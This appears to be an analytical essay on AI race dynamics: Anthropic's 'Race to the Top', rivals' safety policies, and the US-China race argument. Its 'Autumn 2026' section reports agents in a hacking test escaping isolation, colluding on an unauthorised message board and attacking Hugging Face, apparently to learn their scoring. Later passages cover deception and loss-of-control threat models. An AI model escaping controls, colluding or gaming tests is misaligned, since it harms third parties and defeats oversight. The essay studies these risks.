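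Amodei puts more weight on setting an example. In what he calls the Race to the Top, a frontier company publishes safety techniques that others can adopt, and its good practices attract staff and customers its competitors also want. When someone accepts a job at Anthropic, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down which practice won them over. After a few candidates do this, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the mechanism but suspects that some candidates say whatever they think Anthropic wants to hear.

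Imitation of Anthropic's safety policy is better evidence, because outsiders can count the companies that copied it. Anthropic published the first version in September 2023. Williams and Freund report in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that 11 other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, and that these served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. Anthropic has also lobbied for such laws. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay from June 2026, Amodei credits the company with helping to pass three state laws that require developers to disclose their safety procedures. He also asks for much more, including compulsory third-party tests and a government power to block the release of dangerous models.

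Amodei denies that the Race to the Top means "rushing to build safe AI faster than others can build unsafe AI", but he admits there is a "real tension". The leading company has more power to raise the others' standards, but "being ahead also accelerates the field". Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic is running two races, one towards better safety practices and one towards superintelligence, and drawing its competitors into both. That is a bad trade if, as Mowshowitz believes, even the best safety practices are still far from adequate.

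### When entry lowers the risk

Whether the bargain is a good one depends on a few quantities. Leaving imitation aside for a moment, a careful company that enters the race lowers the total risk only if

(chance of displacing the worse developer) × (its risk − ours) > the risk that added competition creates for everyone.

Suppose that without the careful company, a reckless one will build powerful AI first, with a 20% chance of catastrophe. The careful company would run a 10% risk and has a 30% chance of finishing first. If it joins the race, the overall risk falls by 30% × (20% − 10%), or 3 percentage points, to 17%. But a second competitor also makes everyone hurry. If that haste adds 4 points whoever wins, the overall risk rises to 21%, so the careful company has made catastrophe more likely by joining, even though its own system is safer than its rival's.

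The Race to the Top adds another gain, because a rival that copies the careful company becomes safer even when it wins. If copying cuts the rival's risk from 20% to 18%, and it still wins 70% of the time, the total risk falls by another 1.4 percentage points, to 19.6%. That is just below the 20% the world faced without the careful company.

Amodei concedes that the Race to the Top also works, though less powerfully, for a company that is not in the lead, so a useful comparison is between a company that leads and one that deliberately stays a close second. All figures in this comparison are invented.

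| | Leads the field | Stays a close second |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of displacing the worse developer | 30% | 10% |
| Gain from displacing it | 3 points | 1 point |
| Cut in the rival's risk through copying | 2 points | 1.5 points |
| Gain from copying | 1.4 points | 1.35 points |
| Risk from added competition | 4 points | 1 point |
| Total risk (20% without the company) | 19.6% | 18.65% |

Second place is better in this example because the company keeps nearly all its influence and causes much less haste. If nobody copied a company in second place, its total would be 20%, and leading would be slightly better. So to justify leading, a company has to show that its influence depends heavily on being ahead, or that it has a good chance of displacing someone much worse.

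None of these quantities is easy to estimate. A company can use its present lead to judge its chance of displacing a rival, but it also has to consider what would have happened if it had never existed. Some of its researchers would have worked for the rival and might have made it safer.

The calculation also assumes that only the first system matters. If the rival finishes its system a few months later, and the two dangers are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − (0.9 × 0.8), or 28%, which is worse than leaving the rival to build alone. Coming first helps only if the careful company's system can protect people from the rival's, or if the careful company can stop the rival from finishing. Amodei expects well-built AI to be among the best defences against AI that others build carelessly. Stopping the rival would take something like a decisive strategic advantage, and a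 company with that much power is one of the dangers people want to avoid.

Outsiders can compare two developers' risks by looking at their accidents, their test results and how they treat warnings from their own staff, but this evidence comes from present systems and the dispute is about much stronger ones. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thinks people's opinions of Anthropic depend on how hard they expect it to be to make powerful AI safe. If careful work with roughly today's methods is enough, a well-run laboratory could be far less dangerous than a sloppy one. But both are likely to fail if the problem is much harder than that, which would make them almost equally dangerous. Hubinger's admission that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence is a reason to worry about the second possibility.

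The risk from added competition equals the number of months by which a new entrant brings powerful AI forward, multiplied by the risk that each lost month adds. Eight months at half a percentage point each would produce the 4 points in the example. Historians might one day work out the number of months from release dates and internal documents that show why companies moved their launches. The risk per month is the same kind of shaky judgement as the probabilities of catastrophe.

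### "If I don't, someone else will"

Even if a company correctly calculates that building powerful AI first would reduce the risk, it may be wrong to build it. Philosophers have argued for half a century about a cruder version of its defence, the no-difference argument, which holds that if a harm will happen anyway, taking part does not make the world worse and so is not wrong. In *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975), Jonathan Glover examined how people use this argument to justify harmful work, such as selling arms, by saying that someone else would do it if they refused.

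Glover had some sympathy with this argument. If only consequences matter and refusing would change nothing, it is hard to see a reason to refuse. But he thought people too easily accept that refusing would change nothing, because taking part often has side effects and because harms too small to notice can add up. In his best-known example, a hundred armed bandits come upon a hundred villagers, each with a bowl of a hundred beans. Every bandit takes one bean from every bowl. No villager can notice what any single bandit has taken, but all the bowls end up empty. An AI company that adds imperceptibly to the pressure on its competitors is in a similar position to one of the bandits.

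Derek Parfit took this further in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He described two people who shoot a man at the same moment, when either bullet would have killed him. Neither shooter made a difference to whether the man died, but it would be absurd to acquit them both. Parfit concluded that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together do harm, even if that one act harms no one. The same reply applies to two laboratories that each justify building powerful AI by saying the other would build it anyway.

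A careful company claims more than Glover's arms dealer does, because it expects the outcome to be better if it takes part. Bernard Williams had already described a similar case in *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973). George, a chemist who needs work, is offered a job in a laboratory that develops chemical and biological weapons, which he opposes. If he declines, the job will go to a more zealous man. A utilitarian would apparently tell George to accept, because the weapons would then be developed more slowly. Williams objected that this treats George's deepest convictions as one more item in the calculation, even though George has a special responsibility for what he does. Glover was wary of such appeals, because someone who refuses to take part while others suffer more for it may care too much about their own virtue.

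Most people will probably side with George if he takes the job and actually slows the work down. But integrity aside, his case differs from an AI company's because he fills a vacancy, which leaves the number of people making weapons unchanged. A new laboratory adds another developer, and the worse one usually keeps working, now with a competitor to beat. George's dilemma fits the individual researcher better, since a laboratory that loses a cautious employee can hire a less cautious one.

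### Two laboratories that set out to be the better builder

OpenAI's founders, whose emails show that they feared a DeepMind dictatorship, argued that by building powerful AI first they could displace a worse developer, Google. OpenAI overtook Google for a time, but Google is still at the frontier.

In 2021 Amodei and several other former OpenAI employees started Anthropic to be a more careful laboratory than OpenAI, which had itself set out to be the better builder. Musk started xAI in 2023, partly because he distrusted OpenAI and Google. Sutskever left OpenAI in 2024 and founded Safe Superintelligence. Fear that the leader could not be trusted has therefore produced several new competitors, and the companies that worried their founders are still operating.

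This history is strong evidence against displacement, but weaker evidence about the other terms. Google had the researchers and computers to build large language models on its own, and nobody knows how much longer it would have taken. Some critics believe that OpenAI's rapid scaling of its GPT models and Anthropic's arrival as a competitor each sped up AI development so much that no later safety work could make up for it. They may be right about OpenAI, whose ChatGPT started a commercial rush in November 2022. The charge is harder to prove against Anthropic in its early years. According to its *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), the company trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. Anthropic released Claude only after ChatGPT had narrowed the gap between Claude and publicly available models.

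With that decision, Anthropic gave up the chance to launch the first hugely popular chatbot, and it delayed the arrival of one by at most the few months until OpenAI launched its own. This makes Anthropic's later policy easier to understand. If one company's restraint makes a difference only until a competitor acts, its leaders will be tempted to promise restraint only when competitors do the same.

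### Safety rules that depend on rivals

Both companies have written such conditions into their safety rules. OpenAI announced in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that it "may adjust" its requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It set four conditions: it would first confirm that the risk landscape had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and still keep its safeguards at a more protective level. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause.

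The condition about overall risk turns the no-difference argument into company policy. Once a dangerous system is on the market, a second one may add little to the danger, and the condition would then let OpenAI release it. A third company could make the same argument for its own system, with even better reason. Each release might pass the test even if together the releases made the world far more dangerous than the first system alone did. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI began to rewrite the framework in August 2026, after its model Astra came close to the framework's critical threshold for hacking ability.

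Anthropic broadened its clause over time. According to Williams and Freund, the 2023 policy let the company loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a bad actor scaling so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent. The second version let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protection, in which case Anthropic would also press the US government to act. These clauses were in a footnote, and most readers noticed only the main promise, that Anthropic would stop training and releasing models if it could not keep the risk acceptably low.

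The company dropped that promise in February 2026. An executive, quoted by Semafor, said it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of others from what it recommends to the whole industry. It kept its existing protections and added regular reports on the total risk from its models and a public list of safety goals. But some stronger measures, including security good enough to stop a foreign state from stealing its models, became recommendations. Anthropic changed the rule in advance, and acknowledges in the policy that the situation it fears, where a careful developer pauses and careless ones press on, "has not yet arisen".

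Williams and Freund disliked the revision at first but came to prefer it to the alternatives. The old promise gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, since admitting it could have forced a costly pause. They also doubted that Anthropic would have paused, and they prefer an honest policy to one that the company would break. But *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* describes many close observers who think Anthropic broke its word, some of whom have stopped believing any laboratory's commitments. Williams and Freund worry that other companies will follow Anthropic's example by copying the weaker promises but not the new reports.

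The July 2026 version still commits Anthropic to delay in two cases. Both involve "highly capable" models, meaning roughly those that can automate or greatly speed up the work of top research teams. In the first case, Anthropic has built or is about to build such a model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will then delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. In the second, Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument about its own system. Anthropic will then delay until its safeguards are as good as theirs.

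Suppose that three laboratories are months away from such a model and that one of them is careless. Anthropic has no clear lead, so its first commitment does not apply. The careless laboratory cannot show that its system is safe, so the second does not apply either. Anthropic would "strongly consider" a pause in other circumstances, but it has not promised one. The policy therefore leaves it free to continue in a close race with one reckless competitor, which is the situation that the rival-first argument is about.

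This stopped being purely hypothetical in November. In *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, Zinner (2026) found a new sentence in Anthropic's stock market listing documents, in which the company disclosed that it had decided it had met its threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up AI research. The threshold requires progress at about twice the rate Anthropic would expect without AI's help, with that help accounting for part of the increase. Anthropic based the decision on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, had calculated from Anthropic's private figures that progress was already 1.97 times as fast as before. However, most of the relevant researchers at both organisations doubted that Anthropic had met the threshold by July.

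Meeting the threshold requires Anthropic to log its critical AI development, search the logs for dangerous behaviour by people or AI systems, and try ambitious new forms of security. It does not require the company to slow down. OpenAI had announced its automated research intern two months earlier, so Anthropic probably could not have had clear evidence that no competitor was close.

### Autumn 2026

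The break-in at Hugging Face was the hardest test of this argument. In July, OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, with some safeguards turned down to show their full ability. The models got around the controls meant to isolate them and, according to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, compromised parts of the company's own research infrastructure as well as Hugging Face's systems. Nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had been communicating on an unauthorised message board and that about 700 joined the attack. They seemed mainly to be trying to learn how OpenAI was scoring the test.

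In his September essay, Amodei compared the agents to a "fanatically devoted collective" whose members sacrificed themselves for the group. The damage was small, but he feared that within six to twelve months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet. He wrote that it would be a mistake to see the failure as OpenAI's alone, because similar though less severe incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. That is to his credit, but it also suggests that the difference in risk between the two companies may be smaller than Anthropic's case for being at the frontier requires.

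Coxon reached that conclusion while working at Anthropic. "Neither company is acting responsibly", he wrote in a resignation post quoted by Axios, and he did not want to contribute to their race. In October, Yoshua Bengio went further in an essay titled *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. Hubinger shares Coxon's fears but stayed at Anthropic.

Their disagreement is close to George's. If cautious researchers leave and the laboratories carry on at the same speed, the systems will probably be less safe. But if enough leave, the laboratories may have to slow down, or the public may become alarmed enough to force them to. A single resignation rarely has either effect, though Coxon's attracted a lot of attention. A researcher deciding alone has a decent reason to stay if their work makes the models safer, and a much weaker one if they mostly help the company look safe or build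 faster.

On 28 September, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that OpenAI had cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said that the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks. On the same day, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers should have to document the safety of a frontier training run before continuing it. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November. It therefore lost about a month or two, which showed real restraint but did not amount to letting a competitor win.

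Amodei responded to the summer's events with a three-step plan. Each frontier company would first give outside evaluators the same kind of access its employees have, so that they could check its training methods and report incidents. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law makes such agreements difficult. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step alone. In November Amodei also outlined a law that would include a speed limit to stop AI from fully taking over the improvement of AI.

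A careful company that enters the race alone adds to the competition. Pacing, in which companies agree to slow down together, would reduce the haste for all of them. It would also remove much of the need for the displacement argument, since a less careful developer held to the same standards would not be so much worse than a careful one.

Rivals responded faster than a cynic would have predicted. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) reports that Altman and Musk both welcomed the plan. Anthropic gave six METR staff employee-like access in October. By mid-November, according to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the company had brought in METR and three other organisations, with rules on conflicts of interest and settling disputes. At the start of December, it proposed thresholds that no laboratory should cross without showing that its safeguards work. *OpenAI proposes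 shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reports the company's argument that a laboratory holding back alone can lose ground to competitors. OpenAI left open where the first threshold should lie and how a developer could pass it.

This is the best evidence yet for the Race to the Top, because a competitor adopted a specific and inconvenient practice within about two months of Anthropic's committing to it. The evidence is not clean, because OpenAI had just suffered the industry's most embarrassing accident and had strong reasons of its own to invite outsiders in. It also doesn't prove that Anthropic had to be in the lead, since a company in second place or a government could have made the same offer.

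### Whether money shapes the argument

Karpf, who studies the writings of technology executives, believes that Amodei's concern is sincere but "clearly takes a back seat to his commercial ambitions". He points out that Amodei proposed pacing AI development when Anthropic was winning and preparing to sell shares to the public. A slowdown that kept the companies in their current order would benefit the leader. Karpf also complains that the regulation Amodei favours would require others to adopt practices that Anthropic already follows.

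Karpf is also sceptical of the embedded evaluators. Bank supervisors have authority because the government sends them and can impose large fines. An evaluator at an AI company is there at the company's invitation, and may earn a fifth of what its employees earn for similar work. Karpf expects many evaluators to eventually apply for jobs at the companies they evaluate. He compares the arrangement to the energy company Enron's relationship with Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to expose its fraud. The METR staff at Anthropic have more independence than Karpf feared, because Anthropic can require narrow redactions to their reports but cannot veto them. But Anthropic could still end the arrangement unless a law prevented it.

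Anthropic's stock market listing made the conflict harder to ignore. The company went public on 19 November and raised more than $81 billion at an initial valuation of $1.5 trillion, according to *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). A day earlier, a public statement led by the Center for AI Safety, which publishes the newsletter, had criticised the company for the risks it was taking. More than 1,000 people have signed the statement, including Nobel laureates.

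Lobbying supports the charge better than the listing does, because it shows what the companies want when a law might bind them. A draft federal bill from Anthropic leaked in October, and safety advocates complained that it would make a dangerous model harder to stop. The company promised to revise it (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). Mowshowitz thought the draft was not clearly better than no bill, because it would have overridden so much state law. By November Amodei was arguing that a federal law should mostly set minimum requirements that states could add to, and that it should not weaken companies' liability for harm. OpenAI's record is similar. Axios quotes Alex Bores, a New York legislator, on the company's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in several states.

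The companies have also made decisions that cost them money. Constantin reports that OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% to its computing needs, and the company says it lost some competitive ground by pausing the training and evaluation of its most capable models. Anthropic held back its first model in 2022, and Amodei says it has given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" at many points since. Mowshowitz, who admires neither company, agrees that Anthropic sometimes makes substantial sacrifices to do the right thing, but not always. The evidence about OpenAI is also mixed. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Financial Times report that in July the company disbanded the team responsible for assessing catastrophic risks, which OpenAI disputes.

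These costs make it hard to believe that the talk of catastrophe is only marketing, but they do not make the companies good judges of their own case. A company's leaders have to estimate how likely they are to displace someone worse, how much worse that competitor is and how much haste their own presence causes. They will be tempted to overestimate the first two and underestimate the third, and each error favours the conclusion they profit from. Sincere people make these errors too, perhaps more readily, because they do not suspect themselves of bias.

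A sceptic could test the argument by discounting the companies' estimates. In the earlier example of a company that leads the field, its entry lowers the risk by only 0.4 percentage points, from 20% to 19.6%. If its real chance of displacing the rival is 25% instead of 30%, the risk stays at 20% and its entry brings no benefit. Because such a small error can remove the benefit, someone with nothing to gain from the answer should judge the argument. This is a stronger reason for independent evaluators and binding rules than any doubt about Amodei's honesty.

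The restraint so far has also been limited. OpenAI delayed a model by weeks and Anthropic delayed its first by months, but neither has left the frontier on the grounds that its presence was making the race worse. Amodei says that Anthropic would stop if it believed that nobody could build AI safely. The displacement condition would require a company to leave in more cases than that, since a company could think safe AI is possible and still find that it was adding more danger than it removed. Since November, acting on such a finding would also mean telling new shareholders, who had just paid $81 billion, that the company should no longer compete.

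## The argument that a hostile state must not build it first

Amodei wants the AI industry to slow down, but in his September essay he argued that democracies could safely slow by no more than their companies' lead over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. His reasons, quoted in Bauschard's *The Race to What?* (2026), were that the Chinese projects would "run the alignment risks that US companies are carefully preventing", and that if they got through those risks they could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones.

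This is the national form of the rival-first argument. A careful company mostly fears a competitor that builds powerful AI badly, but a government also fears a rival that builds it well, because an obedient superintelligence would give a hostile state what it needs to dominate everyone else.

### The case for getting there first

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case in *Situational Awareness*, an essay series from June 2024. He expected superintelligence to give its owner a military advantage "perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons", and wrote that in the race to AGI "the free world's very survival will be at stake". According to Rendall and colleagues, he also feared that superintelligence could make totalitarian rule permanent. Dictators have always depended on soldiers and police who might refuse an order, and a dictator with obedient machines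 would need far fewer of them. A country defeated by such a regime might therefore never recover, as countries can after an ordinary war.

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen called Chinese dominance of AI the "single greatest risk" that the technology poses. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) predicted that if China gained a decisive advantage in AI, America's economic and military dominance would "evaporate". Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* points out that the more important someone thinks AI will be, the more it should matter to them that the free world gets it first. On this view, people who worry about superintelligence should care most about who builds it.

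Critics of the 2026 proposals to slow down use the same reasoning. Bessent objected that China would not join a pause. The logic is clear, since a country that slows down alone gives its rival time and cannot take that time back if the rival uses it badly. That September, Trump played down the calls for a slowdown, saying the United States was leading China and would continue to.

All these versions rest on four assumptions that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum grant for the sake of argument: AGI is feasible soon, it brings a decisive strategic advantage, a country's security depends on who gets that advantage, and a rival is racing to build AGI or is likely to start.

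The first assumption matters because few governments would run large risks to win a race that might end in a hundred years. It is also the hardest of the four to dismiss at the end of 2026, now that AI helps build new AI systems. But a short timeline strengthens the case for caution as well as for racing.

### What a lead would have to consist of

A country can be ahead in AI without having a decisive strategic advantage. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum imagine AI progress as a series of numbered capability levels. The advantage may depend on the size of the gap, so a country at level 30 might be able to dominate one stuck at level 15 but not one at level 29. Supporters of racing tend to assume instead that at some level AI becomes strong enough to defeat anyone who is even one level behind.

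A rough calculation shows how large the gap might have to be. Rendall and colleagues quote a forecast by the philosophers William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse that AI could deliver a century's worth of technological progress in a decade. At that pace, a six-month lead would be worth five years of ordinary progress. That would be useful, but an army with 2021 equipment would not be helpless against one with 2026 equipment. A three-year lead would be worth thirty years, and an army with 1996 equipment would be in serious trouble, though its nuclear missiles would still work.

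Even this calculation holds only if inventions turn into weapons at once. Bauschard complains that people who worry about a Chinese lead seldom say what China would be leading in. One country might have the best model while the other has more robots, more factories or better cyber defences. The United States is estimated to have more than ten times as many data centres as China, though the counts vary with the definition. But China is the world's largest manufacturer, and fielding AI-driven drones takes minerals, factories, energy and trained units as well as a good model.

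The political scientists Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe reached a similar conclusion from the history of technologies such as electricity, which changed armies by spreading slowly through whole economies. According to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, Ding and Dafoe think a country is unlikely to turn an advance in AI quickly into military dominance. The country that gains most from such a technology may be the one that uses it most widely, regardless of who invented it.

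A follower can also narrow the gap by training its own model on the answers of a better one, a technique called distillation, or by stealing the better model. Security specialists rate AI developers on a five-level scale, where level 5 means a developer can stop a top-priority operation by a well-resourced state. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum wrote in 2025 that most companies were thought to be at level 2 or 3, and that no quick fix would get them to 4 or 5. According to *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), Chinese intelligence has "almost certainly" penetrated every American frontier laboratory. If that is even partly true, money the United States spends to accelerate its own laboratories also accelerates China's.

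The best answer to these objections is that an intelligence explosion could turn a small lead into an enormous one before anybody has time to steal or copy the results. A system that designs weapons might also design the factories that make them. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that this could happen, but point out that a country gains an advantage only if it still controls its AI at the end. An explosion would leave very little time for safety checks, so the leader is most likely to lose control in the same scenario where its lead grows fastest.

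### Whether nuclear deterrence would survive

A state with nuclear weapons can deter an invasion even if it is far weaker in every other kind of military power, provided that enough of its weapons would survive a first strike. The owner of a superintelligence would therefore have to overcome the nuclear forces of China or Russia to dominate either country. Some analysts fear that a superintelligence could track submarines and mobile missile launchers precisely enough to destroy them all, or build a missile defence that stops every missile.

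It would have to do this almost perfectly. Suppose a country has 100 well-hidden launchers and an attacker has a 98% chance of destroying each one. If the chances are independent, the attacker has only a 13% probability of destroying all of them (0.98 multiplied by itself 100 times), and on average two survive. At 99.9% the probability rises to about 90%, which still leaves a one-in-ten chance of retaliation. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) notes that the United States might win an all-out war with China but would not risk losing a major city to do so. The chances might not be independent, however, because a superintelligence might find a single flaw, say in the system that transmits launch orders, and disable every launcher at once.

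The political scientist James Fearon doubts that superintelligence would end nuclear deterrence. As Rendall and colleagues summarise his argument, nuclear powers could take countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome, and brilliant ideas would still have to go through procurement and production. Fearon also asks how anyone can usefully define something that people cannot yet conceive of. Rendall and colleagues reply that a threat can be hard to conceive of without being improbable. Nobody before modern medicine could have described a virus, but biological warfare turned out to be a danger. Using a comparison from other writers, they suggest that people guessing whether a superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power may be like gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them.

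Neither side can settle this with evidence. But Fearon's doubts count against racing more than his opponents' replies count for it, because a government that races accepts definite risks for an advantage that may not exist. Even a false belief that an American AI could find their submarines might make Chinese or Russian leaders quicker to launch in a crisis.

This suggests that a decisive strategic advantage is possible but would take either a very long lead or a very fast intelligence explosion. If it takes a long lead, a country that falls a few months behind still has time to catch up, copy the leader or build defences.

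### Whose hands it would be in

The third assumption is easy to accept in its selfish form, because any government would be alarmed if a rival could dominate it, whatever the rival's political system. There are also good reasons to accept the moral form. China's government holds no free national elections and already uses technology to control its population, and few people outside China would choose it to rule the world.

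Amodei's claim that Chinese projects would be more careless is weaker. An American company's agents carried out the break-in at Hugging Face. Chinese projects should also be compared with the American project that a race would produce, which might be much less careful than Anthropic at its best. Rendall and colleagues observe that the Trump administration has said it wants global dominance in AI but has shown little concern about alignment.

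Bauschard sees a contradiction in Amodei's position. Amodei warns that AI might escape human control, but when he writes about China, he assumes that the same systems will obey whichever government owns them. Amodei could answer that he is describing two separate dangers, either of which might come true, and his sentence about the Chinese projects does mention both. But a government weighing the benefits of winning has to discount them by the chance that its own AI will not obey it.

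### What China appears to want

The fourth assumption is about China, and people can check it against what Chinese officials and companies say and do. In October 2026 Rendall and colleagues judged that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence" and saw nothing like the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race. They also quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at Cambridge, who finds that the story of a Chinese race for superintelligence and lasting dominance has been promoted almost entirely by people in or linked to the United States. Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which have an obvious interest in it. A year earlier, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum noted that governments were putting relatively little money into frontier systems, researchers still moved between countries, and developers published many leading models for anyone to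 download.

China's main published plan for AI, the "AI Plus" initiative that the State Council set out in 2025, is about using the technology. Cowhig (2026), in *2026*, describes it as a strategy for spreading AI through the economy, government, research and everyday life. A government with such a plan might still hope to lead the world, but by using AI in places such as factories and hospitals. The English introduction to *China's AI Strategy*, an essay by the Beijing political economist Di, calls the American pursuit of superintelligence a costly and risky bet. Di himself considers China's AI industry more resilient than America's.

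Other official writing sounds much more competitive. In *准确把握人工智能发展前沿与竞争格局*, an article on AI competition in the Communist Party's theory journal *Qiushi*, Yu (2026) reported that Xi Jinping sees faster AI development as a strategic question for the country. In *Seizing the Commanding Heights of the Intelligent Era*, published in the same journal, Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026) wrote that China had entered the first tier of AI powers and was at a "critical window". This sounds a lot like the American language of "Winning the Race".

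AGI has also become an explicit part of Chinese planning. The Chinese term for it was ambiguous, and when Beijing used it in 2017 it could have meant just AI with many uses. ChinaTalk's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* points out that the new Five-Year Plan lists AGI separately from general-purpose large models, which makes that reading hard to defend. More and more Chinese scientists see self-improving AI as a promising route to AGI, although they generally don't expect the rapid, software-driven intelligence explosion that people in Silicon Valley do.

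In September 2026 China's state security minister, Chen Yixin, published an essay on the dangers of AI. According to China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026), he called AI a new strategic battleground among major powers. He worried about hostile forces spreading political rumours with AI-generated text and video, about automated hacking, and about Chinese users putting sensitive data into foreign AI products. He complained that other countries restrict exports of advanced technology in the name of national security, and he wanted more Chinese research on chips and software. The article mentions neither superintelligence nor AI escaping human control. Chen seems to fear for the Party's hold on power, which is compatible with both a race and tight controls on Chinese developers.

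Concern about superintelligence itself has come from scientists and, more recently, from the Party press. In China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026), whose full headline ends "Better slow than sorry", Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences told a *People's Daily* commentator that safety had to come first. Then, on 16 November, *Qiushi* warned that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals that conflict with human expectations and threaten human survival. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) quotes the China specialist Matt Sheehan, who considers the *Qiushi* article the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. But some readers may take the article as the journal's own opinion rather than a change of policy, and it does not call for a slowdown.

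Chinese laboratories are not slowing down. The AI company Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist calls recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI, "a very plain idea". Jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese companies have started to believe in AGI but not in superintelligence.

This is good evidence that China wants to lead in AI, but not that it is racing to dominate the world. Public documents would not reveal a secret programme, but a large one would need enormous numbers of chips and a great deal of electricity, so foreign intelligence agencies would have a fair chance of noticing it. A stronger argument for racing is that a country can reach superintelligence without aiming for it, because its companies keep trying to make models that train themselves. If American developers stopped, Chinese ones might take the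 lead within a year or two and only then realise what they had. That possibility gives the United States a reason to watch China closely and not to fall far behind. It is a much weaker reason for an all-out race, which could convince Chinese leaders that they need to race too.

The *Qiushi* article makes this harder to predict, because leaders who take an intelligence explosion seriously have new reasons both to cooperate on preventing one and to fear an American one.

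### The race defeats its own purpose

Katzke and Futerman accept the premises of the case for racing and try to show that anyone who believes them should be afraid to race. The first premise is that superintelligence will give a decisive military advantage to the first state that builds it. This would take a sudden leap in capability, because rivals could match or interfere with a gradual improvement, and the state would also need some way to defeat a nuclear deterrent. The second premise is that states act rationally, know what superintelligence could do and care above all about their own survival. Without this second premise, China would have no reason to race, so the United States would have no reason to hurry.

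The first danger is war. If both premises are true, Chinese leaders will see an American superintelligence project as a threat to their country's existence and will want to stop it before it succeeds. They could sabotage data centres and chip factories by cyberattack or strike them with conventional weapons, and they might expect Washington to limit its retaliation to avoid nuclear war. In one war game about a race to transformative AI, players who had fallen behind regularly ended up in direct military conflict. Amodei wrote in 2024 that democracies should use AI to achieve "robust military superiority", and hoped that this might lead to an "eternal 1991", after the year the Soviet Union collapsed. Katzke and Futerman remark that such statements give Beijing and Moscow good reason to worry.

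Katzke and Futerman consider three ways the United States might race without a serious risk of war. China might fail to understand what superintelligence means, but then it would not be racing, and the United States would have no reason to race either. The United States might keep its progress secret, but that would be difficult because the project's energy use, construction and supply chains would be large enough to reveal it. Or China might hold back from war because it expected to win the race, but then the race would be very close and neither side would have time to spare for safety.

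If Chinese spies can steal the results, China keeps pace and the United States gains no decisive advantage. If they can't, China has more reason to attack.

The second danger is that the United States avoids war but loses control of the AI it has built. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely this is in general, but they argue that if the premises of the race are true, losing control is more likely and would be worse. A system that can defeat a superpower's armed forces can also defeat those of the country that built it. To be that useful in war, it would probably have to pursue goals on its own. To give its owner a decisive advantage over every rival AI, it would have to improve extremely fast, leaving researchers little time to replace methods of control that had stopped working.

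Even an obedient superintelligence would bring the third danger. Whoever gave it orders, whether a company, a project leader or a few security officials, would have the same overwhelming advantage over fellow citizens that the country had over foreigners. That would make a coup much easier, so the United States might lose the liberal democracy it had entered the race to defend, even if it won. A superintelligence could perhaps refuse unconstitutional orders, as soldiers should, but deciding which orders are unconstitutional takes public debate, which a project racing in secret would not allow.

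Winning is worthwhile for a country only if it gets past all three dangers. If it had an 80% chance of getting past each (an invented figure), its chance of getting past all three would be 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%.

Katzke and Futerman give an example in which building superintelligence is less risky for a country than holding back. The United States is about to build superintelligence and thinks there is a 10% chance that it will lose control of the system. It also thinks there is a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence if the United States holds back, which would end either in loss of control or in Chinese domination. Katzke and Futerman treat these outcomes as equally bad for the United States. A government that cares only about national survival would therefore go ahead, because 10% is less than 20%.

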